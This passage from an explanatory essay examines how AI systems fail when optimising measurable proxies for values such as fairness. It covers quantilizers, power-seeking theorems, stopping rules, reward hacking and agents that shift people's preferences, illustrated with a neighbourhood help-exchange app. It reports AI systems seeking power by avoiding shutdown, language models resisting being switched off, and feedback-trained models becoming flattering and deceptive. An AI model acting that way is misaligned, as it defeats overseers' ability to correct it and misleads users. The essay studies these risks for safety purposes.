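This agent would still fail with a threshold of 4.2, because at that threshold it can preserve at most 0.7 units of beauty, however cautious it is. Designers also have to define what counts as a small change, and that definition is itself a grounding that may omit something. The algorithm for meeting the targets assumes that the agent knows the likely effects of its actions, which is reasonable for a small simulation but not for a neighbourhood full of people.

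### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximising. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, without using a threshold on the score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market, which would have no regard for whether it caused a crash.

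To build a quantilizer, designers start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if, say, a competent person were doing the job. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones whose probabilities add up to *q*, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With *q* at 0.1, it chooses from the top-scoring tenth of what the person would do. With *q* at 1, it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the person might conceivably take.

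The design comes with a guarantee. Discarding all but a fraction *q* of the distribution makes each remaining action 1/*q* times as likely as before, apart from an action on the borderline, which gains less. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely. If harm is never negative, it follows that

$$\text{expected harm of the quantilizer} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of the base distribution}$$

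This holds however wrong the score is. For example, suppose uHelp's members have proposed 1,000 norms, all equally likely under the base distribution. One of them has the highest alignment score but would ruin the community, which counts as a harm of 100. The others do no harm.

| Fraction *q* | Average percentile of the chosen norm's score | Chance of ruin | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 0.1% | 0.1 |
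| 0.5 | 75th | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 95th | 1% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99.5th | 10% | 10 |
| 0.001 (a maximiser) | 100th | 100% | 100 |

Lowering *q* brings most of the improvement in rank before it adds much risk of ruin. Going from *q* = 1 to *q* = 0.1 moves the average choice from the 50th percentile to the 95th and raises the chance of ruin to only 1%. Moving the average choice from the 99.5th percentile to the top raises that chance from 10% to 100%.

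The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the members' own proposals had an expected harm of 20, the bound for *q* = 0.1 would be 200, which is no protection when total ruin counts as 100. Nobody has any reason to trust a base that gives every conceivable norm the same probability, although it would be easy to program. A member who knew that the app drew on the members' proposals could also corrupt the base by submitting the same self-serving norm a hundred times.

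Repeated choices also weaken the bound. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that makes three choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, even if each action is ordinary on its own. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution over plans.

The limit on a quantilizer's harm also limits its success. If people would find a brilliant solution once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 finds it at most once in a hundred. This may be fine for a help-exchange app, where a norm as good as the members' best ideas would be welcome, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted AI to solve problems that people can't.

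Cross and colleagues see their theorems about hidden errors as a reason to build systems that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, instead of relying only on training before deployment. A developer can easily build a rough quantilizer from a language model by sampling ten answers and using the one with the highest score. This makes no answer more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

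Training a model to behave like a quantilizer on its own is harder. Someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI called this an open problem in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter. The proposal instead gives an AI diminishing marginal utility, so each additional gain is worth less to it than the last. Such an AI still maximises expected utility, but it has less reason to gamble on an enormous gain.

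### Options that keep power

Another objection to satisficers is that they may also seek power, meaning the ability to reach many different outcomes later. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent doesn't have to maximise anything to favour options that keep its power.

Their simplest illustration uses the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values one ending at 10, another at 5 and the last at 0. Death gets the 10 in only two of the six ways to assign these numbers, so a maximiser keeps Pac-Man alive in the other four.

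The proof depends on the agent being retargetable, which rules out an agent that always chooses death, whatever its values. If a set of values makes a retargetable agent choose death, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry, or with that of the apple, would make it choose to survive. Each set of values that leads to death is matched by two that lead to survival. In general, if surviving makes more endings possible than dying does, most sets of values lead a retargetable agent to survive.

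Turner has applied the same reasoning to satisficers, and the Pac-Man example shows why it applies. Suppose the agent accepts any ending worth at least 5 and picks at random between acceptable endings. When death is worth 10 or 5, one surviving ending is also acceptable, so the agent survives half the time. When death is worth 0, it always survives. Over the six cases, it survives two-thirds of the time on average, as often as the maximiser.

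For a capable agent in the real world, the equivalent of staying alive might be avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. Replacing a maximum with a threshold does nothing by itself to remove the tendency to do these things.

But an agent that ignores its values and picks one of the three endings at random also survives two-thirds of the time, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable too. So "tends to seek power" may mean only that more of the available options involve keeping power. The result also gives equal weight to every arrangement of values, whereas designers choose groundings for a reason and test them. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far such theorems, including Turner and Tadepalli's, bear on the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

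Turner's argument also covers quantilizers whose base distribution treats all plans as equally likely. It applies less easily when the base distribution is drawn from what people do. If people running a neighbourhood app would try to take control of the city's computers once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most once in a hundred million attempts, however many plans involve taking control.

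### Stopping before the proxy turns

A satisficer stops when its score is high enough. An agent could instead stop when further gains require too large a change in its behaviour. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule of this kind and prove that it avoids Goodhart failures if the designer knows enough about the proxy's error.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. All possible policies together form a many-sided solid. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far the policy lies in that direction. The difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies the same way, and at 90° moving straight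 in the direction of one doesn't change the total for the other.

Suppose training always takes the step that raises the proxy fastest. It first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°. When it reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and move along that side. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly for the same amount of change, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

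The stopping rule follows from this. If *θ* is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change falls below sin *θ* times its greatest possible rate. Until then, the direction of change is less than 90° from every true reward the designer considers possible, so all of them are still rising. For a *θ* of 30°, training stops when the proxy rises at less than half its greatest possible rate.

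Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule works well in the happiness and beauty example, though the example isn't theirs. The true value counts both equally and the proxy counts only happiness, so the angle between them is 45° and training should stop when happiness rises at less than about 71% of its full rate. Starting from 3 units of each, happiness rises at the full rate until the spare budget runs out. After that, more happiness means less beauty, and the rate drops to 55%, so training stops. The next table shows what happens if the designer assumes a smaller angle.

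| Assumed angle | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° (correct) | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 20° | 3.87 | 2.42 | 6.29 |
| 10° | 4.09 | 1.58 | 5.67 |
| 0° | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

With the correct angle, the result is close to the best possible 6.64, even though the agent never measures beauty. A designer who assumed an angle of 10° would end up worse off than at the start. The designer therefore still has to estimate how much unmentioned features could matter, though as a single number instead of a full list of the features. That number may be easier to estimate, but it is still a judgement about the intended value.

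Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate the angle. If a program learned the proxy from examples, its designers may be able to work out a limit on the angle from the learning method and the amount of data. If experts can judge the true reward, even at great expense, designers can compare those judgements with the proxy. They warn that if the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

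The researchers tested the stopping rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, branching trees and worlds with random connections, using randomly drawn true rewards and proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as agents were trained under increasing optimisation pressure. The stopping rule prevented every one of these falls, but it was given the correct angle between the true reward and the proxy, which the researchers could calculate because they had created both.

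Stopping early to avoid a Goodhart failure lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In 80.7% of experiments, the true reward never fell, so stopping early could only lose reward. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a Goodhart failure is essential.

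The experiments used random rewards in small grids, so we can't use them to estimate how often a measurable definition of fairness would fail. They do show that a single number for the proxy's error can be enough to prevent a fall in the true reward, and roughly how much reward is lost by being this cautious.

### How a limited agent can gain from a poor proxy

Marklund and colleagues argue that a safe objective for an extremely capable agent would need an impractical amount of information. But they also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, a more hopeful result about limited agents. However little information a designer can supply, some combination of a proxy and a positive level of optimisation pressure does better than the best policy without any information.

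In their model, the agent starts from a baseline that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. Its objective is expected proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from this baseline. The optimisation pressure, *λ*, sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The agent then chooses policies by the Boltzmann optimiser's formula, with *λ* as the optimising power and expected proxy reward as the score.

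Suppose there are 50,000 decent policies worth 0.6, 50,000 mediocre ones worth 0.4, and one disastrous policy worth 0. The proxy scores every policy correctly except the disastrous one, which it scores at 1.

| Optimisation pressure *λ* | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 5.5% | 0.56 |
| 30 | 76% | 0.14 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.00 |

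A little optimisation pressure helps the agent tell decent policies from mediocre ones while the disaster is still too rare to matter, but too much makes the disaster almost certain. The proxy is the same in every row, so we can't say whether it is "good enough" without specifying the pressure.

A quantilizer would do better here. With *q* at 0.5, it would discard the mediocre policies and choose the disaster about one time in 50,000, for an expected value of almost exactly 0.6. It never makes any policy more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the baseline. The penalty for leaving the baseline sets no such limit, because a high enough proxy score can always outweigh it.

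The theorem's main condition is that some of the baseline policies may turn out better than others, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain. It establishes that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of pressure exist. It doesn't guarantee that a designer's own proxy is suitable or show how to find the right level of pressure, and the improvement over the baseline could be tiny.

Developers already limit agents in similar ways. When they train a language model on a reward, they often penalise it for moving too far from the original model, or they stop training after a limited time. Marklund and colleagues regard both as ways to limit how much an agent learns about its environment. They accept that a limited agent can produce less value, and say that how to reduce the risk without losing value is an open problem.

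This gives up less in most uses of groundings than it does for the superintelligent agents in their paper. A program that compares twenty norms for uHelp and picks one of the better ones is already a limited agent, and the neighbours would probably not miss the norms that only a vast search could find. They would be worse off only if somebody later expanded the search without rechecking the grounding.

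### Tests of capped and discounted rewards

No one seems to have directly tested satisfaction thresholds for named values such as fairness. The closest experiment is a 2023 study by Ted Moskovitz and colleagues of language models trained on several learned rewards at once, each for a different aspect of good writing. Past a certain point on each reward, higher scores went with worse results on a separate evaluation. The researchers treated these points as limits and had the training process adjust the weight of each reward to keep the model within them, which improved the evaluation results.

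Unlike Montes and colleagues, Moskovitz and colleagues set their limits where each measure stopped being informative, rather than by how important it was. They also found that the right limit for one reward depended on how it correlated with the others, so a designer can't safely set each threshold separately. To find the limits, they needed a separate evaluation, which was itself a proxy for people's judgement. A community that set uHelp's thresholds this way would also need an independent check on whether more offers still meant more help.

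Other researchers reduce the reward where it seems unreliable instead of capping it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses several networks to estimate the value of each action and several simulated annotators to rate it. If the networks disagree with each other, or the annotators do, the action's reward counts for less. An agent can still pursue high scores where the members of each group agree, but it gains little from doubtful ones.

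Singha reports that the method led to up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. The tests compared it with nine other methods in simple grid worlds and simulated robot control. It also kept safety violations near zero with 10% to 30% random noise in the annotators' ratings.

The 93.6% is the largest reduction, not the average, and it comes from the paper's own benchmarks, which used simulated annotators instead of people. The method also assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where the estimates disagree. This may hold for situations that were rare in the networks' training data, but annotators can all agree on a wrong reward if a grounding omits something. If three annotators judged uHelp only by its counts of offers and requests, they would all give full marks to a volunteer who promised to help and never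 turned up.

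## Whether revising groundings over time keeps them accurate

People can watch how a grounding works and revise it when it goes wrong, much as a parliament amends a law. If they revise it soon enough, a mistake does only limited harm, so a defender of measurable definitions doesn't need one that never fails.

Osman and d'Inverno write that value taxonomies evolve, though not frequently, as communities gain experience and add new concepts and properties. A community might vote on the changes or negotiate them, but Osman and d'Inverno leave the details of reaching agreement for future work.

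### Correcting one error and allowing another

Osman and d'Inverno imagine the uHelp community adding a property that counts offers, because the original property counts only the times a member was chosen and so bars willing members whom nobody picks. Suppose Ana has made 20 sincere offers to babysit, but parents always choose somebody they already know. The original property bars her from asking for anything. The new one, with its inverted ratio corrected, lets her make up to 20 requests. Victor has also made 20 offers, all to repair typewriters, but nobody in the community owns one. Both now want to make 10 requests.

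| Member | Offers | Times chosen | Requests wanted | Rule that counts times chosen | Rule that counts offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 | 10 | Barred | Allowed |
| Victor | 20 | 0 | 10 | Barred | Allowed |

The original rule is unfair to Ana, and the revised rule lets Victor take help without giving any. Since their records are identical, no formula based on these three counts could treat them differently. The community would have to measure something new, such as whether anyone had recently asked for the kind of help on offer. Victor could then offer to babysit and make an excuse whenever a parent chose him, so the community would have to count refusals as well.

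These revisions may still be worth making. Each one makes it harder for Victor to look helpful without helping, and eventually he might find it easier to babysit than to keep up the appearance. But a community that revises its rules in response to complaints will probably fix rules that are too strict faster than rules that are too lax. Ana knows that the app has barred her and can complain. Victor's requests take each volunteer only a little time, and perhaps none of them realises that he never gives anything back.

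### Updating the proxy as the world changes

The uHelp community revises its grounding after something goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under strong assumptions, a person who keeps changing a robot's proxy objective at the right times can lead the robot to the best possible state, even if each proxy includes only two features.

The method depends on each feature's sensitivity, which is how much the true value changes when that feature receives slightly more of the budget. A neglected feature usually has a high sensitivity because a little more of it adds a lot of value for the resources it uses. At regular intervals, the person finds the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity and gives the robot a proxy made up of those two. The robot must keep all the other features constant.

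Their content recommender shows how this works, although they don't do this calculation. With the same four features and the same budget as before, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7. Revenue and engagement are then tied for the highest sensitivity and the other two for the lowest, so the designer can start with one feature from each pair.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
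|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After optimising revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After optimising engagement and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Two proxies are enough to reach the best possible value of 20, whereas maximising revenue and engagement throughout would end at about 14.1, below the starting value.

The first proxy in the table would also lead to 14.1 if the robot didn't have to keep engagement and well-being constant. Changing the proxy therefore works only if the robot's side effects are also limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of features alone.

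Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack certain measurements, and the method requires those measurements. Since any feature may become the most or least sensitive, the designer must be able to measure all of them. In the example, well-being enters the proxy at the second step, although it was too hard to measure at the start. The designer must also know each feature's sensitivity, which requires knowledge of the true value. Unless someone can measure the unmentioned features, nobody can check that the robot is keeping them constant. The proof also assumes compactness, which Neth rejects.

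A defender could reply that people can choose the next proxy without exact measurement. They might see that a platform has plenty of revenue and too little community feeling without putting a number on either. This would help them decide what the robot should work on, but the robot would still need a measure of community feeling to optimise, and that measure might fail in its own way. Neth himself accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes avoid failure.

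### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it as long as things seem to be improving. When things start to get worse, they stop the system, try to build a better proxy and begin again. They only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling, not how large it is or which feature is responsible.

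This strategy is meant to prevent a long decline in the true value. It doesn't guarantee the best state, or even an improvement, because the true value may fall as soon as optimisation begins. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires the designer to estimate the proxy's error in advance, whereas this strategy relies on people responding to what they see.

People have to notice the decline before they can revise the grounding. In the happiness and beauty example, the true value rose from 6 to about 6.58 before it began to fall. If people notice a loss of half a unit and stop the system, the value is about 6.08, still slightly better than at the start. If they notice only after losing a whole unit, it is about 5.58, which is worse than if they had done nothing.

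Some harm also takes time to appear. Suppose uHelp adopts a norm that pushes volunteers to accept more tasks. For the first few months, more neighbours get help and everyone is pleased. Then the volunteers become exhausted and leave. By the time members see a decline, the damage is several months old, and restoring the previous norm may not bring the volunteers back.

People also have to work out what caused the decline. If uHelp's members receive less help in January, the cause may be the new norm, or half of the volunteers may have the flu. Neth points out that a proxy may be making things better while adversaries or unrelated events make them worse overall, in which case stopping would remove something useful. A mild winter could also hide the harm a bad norm was doing. A community could try a new norm on only some of its members and compare them with the rest, but this works less well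 when everyone helps everyone else.

Finally, people have to be able to stop optimizing for a measure once it fails. Neth mentions that laws and institutions may keep a policy going after its measure has failed. For example, a hospital whose funding depends on an alignment score can't simply drop the score when its doctors stop trusting it. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Neth reports some evidence of this in language models, though he says it is unclear how much is role-play. He still thinks it is probably easier to build a system that people can switch off than to construct the best proxy for every state of the world.

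These requirements are easiest to meet in small, slow systems. Members of a neighbourhood app, for example, talk to each other, can often guess why something went wrong, and can return to last month's rules. The requirements are much harder to meet when a system operates in many countries and its effects appear years later.

### When harm comes faster than revision

Even people who notice every problem can revise a grounding only so often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this limits what people can safely let a robot do. They consider a robot that may change any feature, including those the proxy omits. In the worst case, it destroys a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. If this can happen in an instant, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

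The paper therefore also assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources and reduces features outside its proxy only to increase those in it. The person can then choose a proxy of the most sensitive features. For small changes, any rise in this proxy also raises the true value. The person has to stop the robot or update the proxy before the changes become too large.

In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive features at the start, so they make a good first proxy. Suppose the robot raises both by 1 unit a day and lowers diversity and well-being by equal amounts.

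| Day | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

A designer who checks every four days finds the platform in its best possible state and can stop there, but one who checks weekly finds it worse than the original, with no diversity or well-being left. The proxy works well for four days, and almost all the harm happens in the last two days of the week. If the robot worked ten times as fast, the designer would have to check about every ten hours.

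Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that a robot must not change the world too quickly compared with the time people take to react. Revising groundings therefore doesn't remove the need to limit optimisation pressure. A community that can meet only once a month needs a slower or weaker agent than a community that can respond every day.

Revising groundings faster isn't always better. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, distinguish three speeds: how fast the surroundings change, how fast a society revises and absorbs its norms, and how fast its members' values change. If norms lag behind, people stop trusting them or find them irrelevant. If norms change too quickly, people can't coordinate. For example, if uHelp's definition of fairness changed every day, its members would have no reason to build up a good record under the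 current one. Ajmeri and colleagues want researchers to model a sustainable speed, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't estimate one.

#### Rubrics that change during training

Language model training can revise a measure much faster than a community can. In a 2025 study, MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues kept adding criteria to rubrics while a model trained on them. Their method compares the current model's answers with those of a reference model and uses another language model to turn the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics, on several benchmarks and on questions written by experts.

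This supports revision, because new criteria can deal with tricks that didn't exist when somebody wrote the original rubric. But the largest improvement is 8%, and some of the benchmarks also rely on language models as judges. Comparing answers can't reveal a fault that both models share. The method also loses part of what defenders wanted from explicit groundings. People can still read the new criteria, but a program writes them too quickly for a community to discuss each one.

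### Whether a revised grounding is still a fixed target

Spizzirri thinks frequent revision alone doesn't solve the problem. He attributes the trouble to what he calls closure, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the activity it governs, rather than to writing values down. He writes that current methods of updating replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". If a community replaces its definition of fairness every month, for example, its agent still optimises a fixed definition until the next revision.

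He distinguishes four kinds of closure:

- Parameter closure: the numbers inside a trained model no longer change.
- Objective closure: the system's target doesn't change in response to what the system does.
- Oversight closure: people no longer monitor and correct the system in any serious way.
- Conceptual closure: the system can't revise the concepts it uses to interpret values.

He counts a system as closed if it has both objective and conceptual closure, even if its parameters keep changing. By this test, uHelp's software is closed. Members can change the importances or ask an engineer for a new property, but the software's target and concepts stay fixed between those decisions.

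This isn't obviously a fault. The people and the software together can revise both the target and the concepts, and defenders of groundings want people to make those decisions. The danger depends on how much harm the software can do before the next revision. Spizzirri partly agrees. He says current methods work because developers update them often enough to keep the gap between the specification and people's values tolerable, and he expects them to fail when a system can exploit that gap faster than people can close it. That seems unlikely for a program that compares a few norms between monthly meetings.

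Spizzirri wants autonomous systems to form and revise their values through continuous interaction with people and through the consequences of their own actions. Such a system would notice, for instance, when a new kind of manipulation had made the old idea of consent inadequate. He compares this process to children's moral development, which adults can observe and correct.

He gives arguments for this proposal but no experiments, and he admits that it has its own dangers. The agent's values could drift away from people's in ways that are hard to detect, somebody could manipulate how those values develop, or the rules for monitoring the agent could become fixed and out of date. Defenders of measurable definitions have a further reason to hesitate, because the agent would give up the written definition that lets people see how a machine defines "fairness". If the agent's idea of fairness changed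 every day, people would struggle to tell whether it had learned something or gone wrong.

### When the value itself changes

Even a grounding that starts out perfect may need revision, because what people value can change. Tzeng and Dignum point out that a concrete definition that works today may become outdated as societies and individuals change. For example, an AI system may have to give sustainability more weight as people become more concerned about the environment.

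A program meant to track such changes has to tell a new value from a temporary compromise. In one of Tzeng and Dignum's examples, an employee values honesty and transparency, but her manager tells her to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. If her virtual assistant learned from her behaviour that week, it might infer that she no longer cared much about transparency. They note that people often make short-term compromises and return to their values later. An assistant that updates slowly will make this mistake less often but take longer to detect a real change.

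Ajmeri and colleagues describe how a whole society could keep its norms in agreement with its members' values, a state they call value-norm equilibrium. The equilibrium doesn't last, because people join and leave, and both values and norms change. To restore it, the organisation can revise its norms, and members can reflect on their values, which may change their priorities or make them aware of a value they hadn't noticed.

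They think a society needs both processes. If only the norms change, the organisation may keep adjusting them to suit passing or unusual demands. In uHelp, a bad week with one greedy member could lead to a strict rule that bars people like Ana for years. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation may need ever more rigid or complicated norms. If the greedy member came to see that he had been unfair, the community wouldn't need a new rule.

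Ajmeri and colleagues want to decide when to revise by measuring the misalignment between values and norms. They suggest watching for patterns of rule-breaking, challenges to the rules, loss of trust and signs that members find a rule unfair or burdensome. Because high compliance may show only that people fear punishment, they also want measures that distinguish fear from real acceptance. They also propose letting members test a norm through small, low-risk violations that serve a value and that the members explain. For example, a uHelp volunteer could help a barred neighbour and record why the rule seemed wrong in that case.

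These signs of misalignment are also proxies, as Ajmeri and colleagues say. This does little harm while people use them to decide when to hold a meeting. But the researchers also suggest that agents and organisations could include misalignment scores in the objectives they optimise. A program that minimised challenges to its norms could do so by responding to members' complaints or by making it harder to complain. Both would improve the score, but the second would disable the process meant to reveal bad norms.

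### Agents that influence the revision

Revision works only if people's judgements provide a check on the agent. An agent that can change those judgements could pass the check without serving people any better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their interactive method requires a robot that doesn't hinder people from changing its proxy. An agent could obey this rule and still persuade people that the proxy needs no change.

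*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people's preferences aren't fixed in advance. After making a choice, for example, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their original preference was weak. Technology can have similar effects. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds altered the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

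These studies show that systems can change people, but not that any system did so to protect its own objective. Even if a system has no such aim, training that rewards approval will favour any way of influencing people that raises approval. Neth says that language models trained on human feedback become flattering and deceptive because users like it.

#### Which judgement should count

Micah Carroll and colleagues have modelled this problem mathematically. In standard reinforcement learning models, the reward function stays the same whatever the agent does. In theirs, a person's current reward function is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it. Designers then have to decide which of the person's successive reward functions to use to evaluate the result.

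In an invented example, members of uHelp think fairness depends on the help people actually give. Enough praise for offers of help would lead them to think it depends on the number of offers instead. A program can choose among three policies, which score differently under the two views.

| Policy | Score by today's view | Score by the later view | View members end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.6 | 0.5 | Today's |
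| Praise every offer | 0.3 | 0.9 | The later one |
| Help volunteers keep their promises | 0.8 | 0.4 | Today's |

If the program learns the members' current view and sticks to it, it helps volunteers keep their promises. If it maximises the approval that members express at the end, it praises every offer, because the members who have changed their minds rate that policy 0.9. Periodic revision wouldn't reveal a problem, because at their next meeting the members would find that the offer count matched their new idea of fairness. Nguyen's travellers, who cancelled dinners for the sake of their step counts, had changed in much the same way.

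According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues' analysis shows that existing training methods make this choice implicitly. Methods that imitate people's behaviour favour the preferences people had when they gave the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favours judgements made after the interaction, and recommender systems often favour immediate engagement.

Carroll and colleagues also examine a cautious standard that accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. In the table, only inaction meets this standard. Praising every offer scores below doing nothing under today's view, and helping volunteers keep their promises scores below doing nothing under the later view. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test and that the test would probably often recommend it. To get further, somebody has to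 say which changes in people's preferences are acceptable.

#### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and not always bad, since teachers and doctors also change what people want. They would let an AI system pursue its best estimate of people's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes people. For example, the system shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate, and people looking back should still approve of what happened. When the system is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

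Approval in hindsight wouldn't stop the program that praises every offer, because the converted members would be happy with the result. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits is meant for this kind of case. It compares people's expected preferences under the AI system with what they would have been under some baseline, such as little or no intervention. If *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the difference at time *t*, the system must satisfy

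$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_t \le \delta \text{ at every time } t$$

Here *B* is the total influence allowed, and *δ* is the largest difference allowed at one time. Suppose uHelp's members would normally give the number of offers 20% of the weight in their idea of fairness, and the program raises this to 30%. The difference is 0.1. If *B* is 1.2 and the community measures once a month, the program reaches that limit in a year, even if the members' views don't change again.

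This example shows two problems with the formula. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control how fast preferences change, but it controls only the size of the difference. If *δ* is 0.15, the program may move the members from 20% to 30% overnight. Under the first limit, a change keeps counting against the program after it has happened, so over a long enough period the limit rules out even a small lasting change that everyone welcomes.

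A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to measure the preferences and choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences are hidden and that asking about preferences can change them. If uHelp asks its members whether it is fair that some people make fewer offers than others, the question already suggests that offers are what matters. Kanwal and Tran also say that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave the measures, limits and baseline open and have not tested the proposal. Each of these would be another measurable stand-in for something people care about, here their freedom to make up their own minds.

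A community can still take simpler precautions. Members could write down what they mean by fairness before a new norm begins and reread it before judging the results. They could also ask people from a community without the norm to look at the same records. If these outsiders found it strange that Victor's typewriter offers counted as help, the community would have reason to investigate, even if every member had come to think it normal.
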